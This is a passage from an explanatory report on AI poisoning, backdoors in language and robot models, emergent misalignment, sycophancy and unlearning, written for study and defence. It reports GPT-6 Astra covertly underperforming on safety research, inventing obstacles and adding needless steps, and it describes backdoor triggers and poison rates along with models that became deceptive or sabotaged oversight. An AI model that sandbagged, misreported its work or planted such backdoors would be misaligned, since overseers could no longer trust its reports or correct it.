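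In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) report a case in which poisoning appears to spread between very different tasks. They altered the written reasoning in some organic chemistry examples, leaving the questions and final answers correct. Models trained on the data then gave biased advice about online privacy, although the training set contained no questions about privacy. They report success rates of over 70 percent across their targets, which also included chemistry advice and computer code.

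The altered reasoning mentioned the products or ideas that the attacker wanted to promote, so the poison was about privacy even though the questions were about chemistry. The result does not show that bad chemistry data damages privacy advice in general, but a developer who sorts the data by task and checks only the privacy examples would miss the attack. The models also scored 10 to 15 percent higher on standard reasoning tests after training on the poisoned data, which gives people a reason to use it.

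An attack confined to one task mostly changes the model's behavior on that task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such changes by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 candidate tasks. It picks the three tasks where the models' predictions differ most, then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for recurring wording that the base model never uses. The paper tests this method on 216 poisoned models and reports that it found the affected task and the inserted content in a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models. It worked best on the most successful attacks. The method requires access to the base model and a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one.

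### Half of the robot tasks

A few poisoned demonstrations can plant a backdoor in a robot. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA for inexpensive hardware, to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean episodes and three poisoned ones. The physical robot then succeeded in about half of its trials with an ordinary instruction and in none of 90 trials when the instruction contained a trigger word. With one poisoned episode, it succeeded in 6.7 percent of triggered trials.

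The trigger word also impaired a model trained on clean data, which succeeded in only 27.8 percent of trials when the word was present. The backdoor therefore accounts for roughly half of the drop from 50 percent to zero. The experiment used one task and one robot, so it provides no evidence about whether the backdoor spreads to other tasks. It also leaves open whether three poisoned episodes would be enough in a larger dataset. The community dataset for the same robot software has about 22,900 episodes, and matching the study's poisoning rate would require poisoning about 230 of them.

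LIBERO's suites of ten tasks allow a proper test. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add demonstrations to a dataset but does not control training. The attack, GoBA, teaches the robot to ignore its instruction when a certain object is on the table and move that object elsewhere.

One experiment varied the share of malicious demonstrations. Every task had a malicious demonstration when the share was 2 percent, but only half of the tasks had one when it was 1 percent.

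| Malicious demonstrations | Success without the object | Failure with the object | Attacker's goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, in every task | 90.1% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| 1%, in half of the tasks | 91.2% | 56.9% | 22.9% |

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues report that, at 1 percent, the object could make the robot pursue the attacker's goal only in tasks with a malicious demonstration. The failure rates are consistent with this: if the poisoned half of the tasks failed 99.6 percent of the time and the other half failed at the ordinary rate of 8.8 percent, the average would be 54.2 percent, close to the observed 56.9. The damage thus stayed almost completely within the poisoned tasks, even though all the tasks shared a checkpoint.

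The tasks still interacted somewhat. If every completion of the attacker's goal at 1 percent happened in the poisoned half, the rate there was 45.8 percent. When all tasks were poisoned, the rate was 66.5 percent, although each poisoned task still had only one malicious demonstration. The demonstrations in the other tasks apparently strengthened the backdoor.

### The same test with a stronger attacker

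Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, got a very different result from a similar amount of poison. They used five malicious demonstrations among 500 for LIBERO-Spatial, one from each of five tasks. These were meant to make the robot ignore its instruction and put a certain cup on a plate whenever that cup was in the scene. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 86.4 percent of triggered trials, and it completed 95.2 percent of its ordinary tasks when the cup was absent.

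The triggered trials covered all ten tasks, with 50 trials each, so 86.4 percent means 432 successes out of 500. Huang and colleagues don't break this down by task, but even if all 250 trials on the five poisoned tasks succeeded, at least 182 of the 250 trials on the unpoisoned tasks must have succeeded too, a rate of 72.8 percent. Having the full 50 clean demonstrations each did not protect the unpoisoned tasks.

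The same reasoning applies to the other suites. Huang and colleagues collected five malicious demonstrations for each suite, so at least five of its ten tasks had none. The table gives results for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Suite | Attacker's goal completed, all ten tasks | Minimum for unpoisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.4% | 72.8% |
| Object | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Goal | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| Long | 68.2% | 36.4% |

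This attacker is much more powerful than a contributor to a public dataset. Huang and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning as well as the data, and they optimised the trigger object's appearance for the model under attack. Two simpler attacks, including GoBA, used ordinary training on the mixed data and achieved the attacker's goal in only 7.6 and 14.8 percent of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial. In ordinary training, the gradients from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted about 68 percent of the time, so the far more numerous clean examples probably kept undoing what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

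The simpler attacks still made the robot fail most trials when the trigger was present. It failed its instructed task in 93.6 percent of these trials under GoBA and 87.4 percent under the other attack, compared with 5.6 percent for a clean model. The failure rates on the unpoisoned tasks must therefore have been at least 87.2 and 74.8 percent. The robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object, and usually failed between lifting it and setting it down. As with Wan and colleagues' language models, failure spread to unpoisoned tasks more easily than the behaviour the attacker wanted.

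This is hard to reconcile with Zhou, Xiao and colleagues' finding that the same kind of attack affected only the poisoned tasks. The two groups used different trigger objects and demonstrations, and they may have trained their models for different lengths of time. Task similarity probably matters too. When Huang and colleagues used GoBA on π0, the robot failed 88.2 percent of triggered trials on LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks all involve moving a bowl to a plate, but 52.4 percent on the more varied LIBERO-Long. The figures for π0.5 were 87.2 and 54.2 percent. Damage confined to the poisoned tasks could explain the LIBERO-Long results. If five poisoned tasks failed every time and the other five failed at a clean model's average rate, the overall failure rate would be 58.7 percent for π0 and 55.2 percent for π0.5.

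Huang and colleagues also tried their attack on a real robot, using one π0.5 model trained on four tasks. When the trigger was present, the robot completed the attacker's goal in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. These results confirm that the attack works outside the simulator. Because every task had two malicious demonstrations, the experiment doesn't test whether the attack spreads to clean tasks on a real robot.

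## Narrow training changes that spread without an attacker

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects, which developers often don't expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The training data contained no trigger and no advice of this kind. *Nature* published Betley and colleagues' study in January 2026.

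### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with vulnerable code. How often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, but 20 percent on eight they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The lower figure is the better estimate of how far the damage spread.

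*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that the effect did not appear in two control groups, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code requested for an educational purpose. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the problem. The model apparently also learned from the context, in which an assistant gave insecure code to people who had no reason to want it. Of the models in the original study, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, showed the largest effects.

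Training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, when the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot in a dataset.

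### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues then looked inside the model for whatever connected bad car advice to bank robbery. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations *a* at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

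Here d_k is the direction of feature k and f_k is how active the feature is. For any text, nearly all the f_k are zero. Many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as sarcasm.

They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. To test whether each feature caused misalignment, they replaced *a* with *a* + *c*·*d_k* while the model was answering, where *c* sets the size of the change. Ten features had strong effects. The feature with the strongest effect was normally active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to ordinary GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it in misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned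 model they examined from every aligned one.

This suggests that the damage spreads through the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining, some of which are malicious. When developers fine-tune the model on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely and so lowers the training loss. But the same character also affects answers on other subjects. Bad car advice and criminal suggestions become more likely along some of the same gradient directions, so an update that promotes one also promotes the other.

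Experiments on reasoning models fit this account. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each answer, much less information than a written example provides, yet rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers also made it broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar persona features in four open-weight models. Steering previously aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

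A little bad data may not be enough to cause this kind of spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was wrong. Even a quarter is 1,500 examples, far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their models. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5 percent of the examples were incorrect, before ordinary tests showed any problem, so it might serve as an early warning.

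More realistic training also did less damage. A model that learned during training to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored zero on the researchers' main test of misalignment.

### How easily retraining reverses it

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent after 35 training steps, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject mostly stopped the spread but did not fully remove the original insecure coding. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

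Later work gives reasons to doubt that recovery is always so quick. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough for recovery. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but it means that a change in style can be mistaken for recovery.

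Retraining can also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, although nobody planted it, and ordinary tests can miss the misalignment if they don't include the contexts that trigger it.

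### Replications and rival explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than its secure-code copy in the two runs. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun.

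The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have kept at least 90 percent of the new skill with no detectable spread. This matches the expectation that training has little effect on other skills at first and much more as it continues. But under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

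The two open models that were consistently affected both had more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein propose that susceptibility rises with size. Fine-tuning on other datasets affects much smaller models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time when prompted on other subjects.

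Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and removed test questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of some misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models.

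| Model | All eight kinds | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Help with mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, hardly changed, so the bad answers caused most of the spread. The spread was very uneven: Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive but otherwise stayed almost the same. Its deception score makes the change look larger than it was, because the models already gave deceptive answers to about half or more of these questions before this training. With a starting rate of 60 percent, a score of 0.43 would mean a rise to 77 percent.

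Some of these differences may not reflect real resistance or weakness. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on tests of ordinary ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method left parts of most of its layers untouched. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much two runs can differ.

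Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the damage from narrow fine-tuning spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, rather than the model switching to an evil persona. For 822 chatbot prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern was almost absent in the original models and in models prompted to play an evil character. The reported correlation is somewhat inflated because it comes from the layer where it was strongest, but the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning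 could predict which prompts would get misaligned answers.

Resemblance here includes format as well as subject. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises with the same content, and converted other datasets in similar ways. Misalignment rates fell by an average of 52.5 percent when models were trained on the programming format. The internal direction associated with misalignment after training on bad medical advice was close to the one for bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) and almost perpendicular to the one for insecure code (−0.04). In one test, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

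This is good evidence against a single switch that controls all emergent misalignment, but it doesn't rule out persona features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had found several such features, active to different degrees after different kinds of training. Persona features could produce the misalignment while similarity determines which prompts activate them. The distance result is more useful for deciding whether two tasks are isolated from each other, because it gives a prediction before training.

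The training data need not be harmful. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on crude toilet humour. Among coherent answers, 5.9 percent were misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.5 percent after the humour training. Another group had found 4.0 percent after training on insecure code. A developer who removed every malicious example from a dataset could still see some misalignment spread beyond the training task.

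### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This raised safety concerns because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, all with the same default personality.

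OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weighting of reward signals can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer five points higher. Training favours honesty if user feedback has less than two sevenths of the total weight, and flattery if it has more. A reward that seems harmless at one weight can therefore change a model's general manner at another.

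The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. Asking users whether they liked the model was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because training on user approval had helped cause it.

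Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this quickly because it still had the old weights. It had no separate sycophancy component to switch off, and even after the rollback it had only an early assessment of which changes had caused the problem. Repairing the new model would have meant more training and testing while people continued to use it.

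Restoring the old checkpoint also removed any improvements in the update. If OpenAI had run separate services for different tasks, it might have rolled back only the one that gave personal advice, unless it had trained them all with the same reward. OpenAI gave no figures for individual tasks, so it's unclear whether the update also made ChatGPT worse at programming or translation.

### A habit rewarded in one personality

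OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious case, with better measurements. The word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175 percent more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, usually in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. It had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy, and in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

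OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. In a separate count of ChatGPT's traffic, however, Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

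The habit then passed to a later model. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on text that a model wrote during earlier training can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid the subject.

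### GPT-6 Astra's weakness at safety research

A fault in shared weights can also stay within one kind of task. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on AI safety projects without disclosing it. The model abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes it at length.

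To isolate the effect, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks in which the code did the same thing and only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version, so it had the skills to do better but used them less when the task looked like safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

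OpenAI then removed different kinds of run from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt was closely associated with the poor work, even when Astra never wrote down a decision to hold back. This association doesn't prove that doubt caused the poor work, since Astra may have had doubts more often on tasks where it would have struggled anyway. But telling the model to be careful increased the gap by half, which is some evidence that doubt contributed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically.

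Much safety research involves things that models learn to avoid, such as bypassing safeguards or training another model to evade a monitor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that these tasks are similar enough to what a model should refuse that it performs them badly, but not similar enough that it openly refuses. If he is right, Astra's weakness is also a case where the effects of training spread further than its developers intended, though only to similar tasks, as we would expect from Li, Dai and colleagues' distance result.

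The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One automated grader had favoured covertly reduced effort in some tests, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap. OpenAI also suspected one fine-tuning dataset, so it subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the final model. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared, although other experiments did not establish that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour. OpenAI had dealt with a fault in GPT-4o by restoring an entire earlier model, but this result suggests that developers may sometimes be able to repair a fault without doing that. OpenAI does not subtract weight changes in this way during its normal training.

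Even a weakness limited to one kind of task can affect many users at once. Two laboratories that use Astra for safety research may get the same poor results and wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

### Robots in use

Nobody appears to have published a report of a field incident in which one flaw in a generalist robot model caused failures across several tasks. In the closest documented case, researchers saw early OpenVLA models and RT-2-X freeze during their own tests.

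This is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Few of these robots work outside laboratories, and most of those that do have only been there a short time. A shared fault would also be hard to recognise, because a dropped part looks like an ordinary malfunction unless someone compares the robot with others running the same checkpoint. OpenAI could search all of ChatGPT's traffic for the word "goblin", but a bad habit in a robot's movements is much harder to search for.

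## Experiments in removing one skill after training

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it had to restore an entire earlier model. A company with a separate service for each task can switch one off and leave the others running. Researchers have tried to give the owners of generalist models a similar option through unlearning, which aims to remove one skill, habit or body of knowledge from a trained network.

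### Refusal, suppression and erasure

Removing a skill can mean three things. In *refusal*, the model still has the skill but doesn't use it, because its developers trained it to decline or a filter blocks the request. *Suppression* changes the weights so that ordinary requests no longer bring out the skill, but a little more training can restore it. After *erasure*, the model needs as much training to relearn the skill as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

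Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasure for facts. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, not 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning would look no different.

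Refusal may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls every request, but it offers little protection once other people can download and fine-tune the weights. If the skill is instead a separate service with its own weights, the owner can achieve all three aims by deleting those weights, provided nobody else has a copy and no other service has learned the same skill.

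### VLA-Forget

In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) tried to remove unwanted behaviour from OpenVLA, such as grasping a red cup when the instruction is "Pick blue cup". The user supplies three sets of examples. The forget set shows the behaviour to remove, and the retain set shows behaviour to keep. The boundary set contains cases that closely resemble the forget set but should still work, such as similar objects with a different instruction.

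The simplest way to make a model forget is gradient ascent, which is training in reverse: each update raises the loss on the forget set. VLA-Forget balances this against the skills worth keeping, by minimising

L_retain + λ_feat L_feat − λ_f L_forget − λ_m L_mismatch.

L_retain is the loss on the retain set, plus a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there. L_feat measures how far the visual features have moved on the retain and boundary sets. L_forget is the loss on the forget set, and L_mismatch measures how much the model's behaviour on that set differs from the original model's. The last two have minus signs because the aim is to increase them. The λs set the weight of each term.

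VLA-Forget edits only some layers. For each layer in the vision encoder and the projector, it computes the gradient of the forget loss, g_f, and of the retain loss, g_r. With the default settings, the layer's score is

(‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖) × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r)),

where θ stands for that layer's weights. The first factor is large if a small relative change to the layer would disrupt the unwanted behaviour. The second depends on the side effects. Unlearning moves the weights along g_f, which harms the retained tasks if g_r points the same way. A cosine of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.5 gives 1.5, so VLA-Forget prefers to edit the second layer. In the language model, it uses a simpler score that compares only the lengths of the two gradients.

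VLA-Forget edits the vision encoder first, then the projector, then the upper layers of the language model. When the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict, it removes the conflicting part. If the model still hasn't forgotten enough, VLA-Forget edits another language layer. All the edits are small additions to the layers, so the owner can reverse them. The original weights still contain the unwanted behaviour unless the owner merges the additions into them.

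Ranjan and Polyzou compared VLA-Forget with four older methods on OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots. The forgetting and retained-utility scores are rescaled losses, not percentages. Violations are the share of test episodes in which the robot still did something forbidden.

| Method | Forgetting | Retained utility | Task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 68% | 17% |
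| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 71% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 78% | 5% |

Gradient ascent removed the behaviour as effectively as VLA-Forget did, but it badly damaged much of the model. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset and on π0-fast, where task success was 38 percent after gradient ascent and 75 percent after VLA-Forget.

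The table has no row for the unedited model because Ranjan and Polyzou do not report its task success. They do report that accuracy in predicting the correct actions on retained tasks fell by 45 percentage points with gradient ascent and by 21 with VLA-Forget, which is still a large drop for an edit meant to leave those tasks alone. Task success rose to 80 percent with gentler versions of the edit, so the unedited model probably did at least that well. But the gentlest version also produced less forgetting, with a score of 87 and violations in 11 percent of episodes. The most aggressive version scored 96 on forgetting and reduced task success to 62 percent.

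### Where the unwanted behaviour is

Ranjan and Polyzou also applied the method to different parts of OpenVLA, to find out whether the unwanted behaviour sits in one place.

| Parts edited | Forgetting | Retained utility | Task success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 85 | 82 | 65% | 12% |
| Projector | 82 | 89 | 75% | 15% |
| Language model | 90 | 88 | 74% | 8% |
| Projector and language model | 92 | 90 | 77% | 6% |
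| All three | 93 | 91 | 78% | 5% |

No single part was enough, which supports their conclusion that the behaviour is distributed across the network. The evidence is weakest for the vision encoder, because leaving it out changed each result by only one point, and results typically varied by one to three points between runs.

The experiment also can't show exactly where the behaviour is stored. The camera picture passes through all three parts in turn, so damage to any of them, including the projector, can disrupt the output and block a behaviour stored in another part.

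### Partial return after rounding

Robot companies often store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This can undo some of the unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and the smaller format can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.4, so the change is lost.

When Ranjan and Polyzou stored the weights in fewer bits, violations after VLA-Forget rose from 5 percent to 6 percent at 8 bits and 8 percent at 4 bits. After gradient ascent, they rose from 5 percent to 12 percent at 8 bits and 16 percent at 4 bits. VLA-Forget is more robust, but some of the unwanted behaviour came back even though nobody had tried to restore it.

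Ranjan and Polyzou did not test whether the behaviour returns after further fine-tuning. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, since most users fine-tune a VLA to adapt it to their own robots. They leave open whether VLA-Forget removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression, and they warn that repeated removals might gradually degrade the model. Their targets were also narrow, such as responses to a blue object. Removing a whole skill, such as folding laundry, could be much harder.

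### Removing a fault

Unlearning can also improve a robot if it targets a fault. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding something, for example by moving the empty gripper to the destination and opening it there.

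The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI had used to find persona features in GPT-4o, to look for features that were more active during these failures than during successes or other kinds of failure. They also recorded where in the image each feature was active, such as on the gripper or the target object. Their method, SOUL, then trains the model to weaken five feature-region combinations associated with the fault and strengthen five associated with success.

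Unlike Ranjan and Polyzou, they report how the unedited models performed. The table gives percentages from simulated pick-and-place tasks.

| | OpenVLA: success | OpenVLA: trials with the fault | π0.5: success | π0.5: trials with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26 | 70 | 41.9 | 40 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 84 | 4.8 | 60 |
| SOUL | 58 | 44 | 54.3 | 22.9 |

SOUL more than doubled OpenVLA's success rate, while gradient ascent reduced it to zero and made the fault more common. Most of SOUL's improvement came from weakening the bad features. Without the step that strengthens the good ones, average success across the two models was 55.2 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for the full method and 34 percent before any editing.

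On average, SOUL preserved 89 percent of what the models had done correctly, so it also broke some working behaviour. In 50 trials on a real robot, the share of tasks completed without the fault rose by 20 percentage points. The fault remained common in simulation, though, and Lee, Park and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning returns it to its old level.

### Blocking a skill without changing the weights

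Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove skills from language models: school mathematics, Python programming, and comprehension of each of seven languages. Their most successful method does not change the models' weights.

The method, Key Space Detection, starts by running the model on examples of the forbidden skill and recording the activations of its neurons. For each neuron it calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and these define a box containing every set of activations within

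μ ± ασ

on all neurons at once. The number α sets the size of the box. When a new request produces activations inside the box, the system stops and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

The method works because different skills produce different patterns of activity. In the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter model, a box with α between about 15 and 20 contained nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. In most tests, the method cut performance on the forbidden skill by more than 80 percent and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10 percent.

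Of the three aims, this method achieves refusal. It would suit a company that serves a model over the internet, and it comes close to switching off one service, since the company can add or remove the check at will. But the network is as capable as before, so the method would not protect a model that other people can download.

### Hazardous knowledge

Most research on removing knowledge from a model's weights concerns weapons. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that has lost this knowledge should score about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

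They also introduced RMU, a method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. If h(t) is the activation at token t, RMU trains the model to reduce

Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. A second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. RMU lowered scores on the hazardous questions to nearly chance, and at first this looked like erasure.

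Deeb and Roger tested whether the knowledge had really gone. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others, chosen so that knowing the first group would not help anyone guess the second. Any improvement on the second group therefore had to come from information that was still in the weights. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

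For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method the researchers tried, including RMU. If the original model scored 62.5 percent, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 40 percent, so 88 percent is much closer to full recovery than to guessing. On one dataset of historical dates, they made the unlearning so strong that it badly damaged the model's other knowledge, but most of the dates still came back.

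Facts that a model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate for these facts below 35 percent. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

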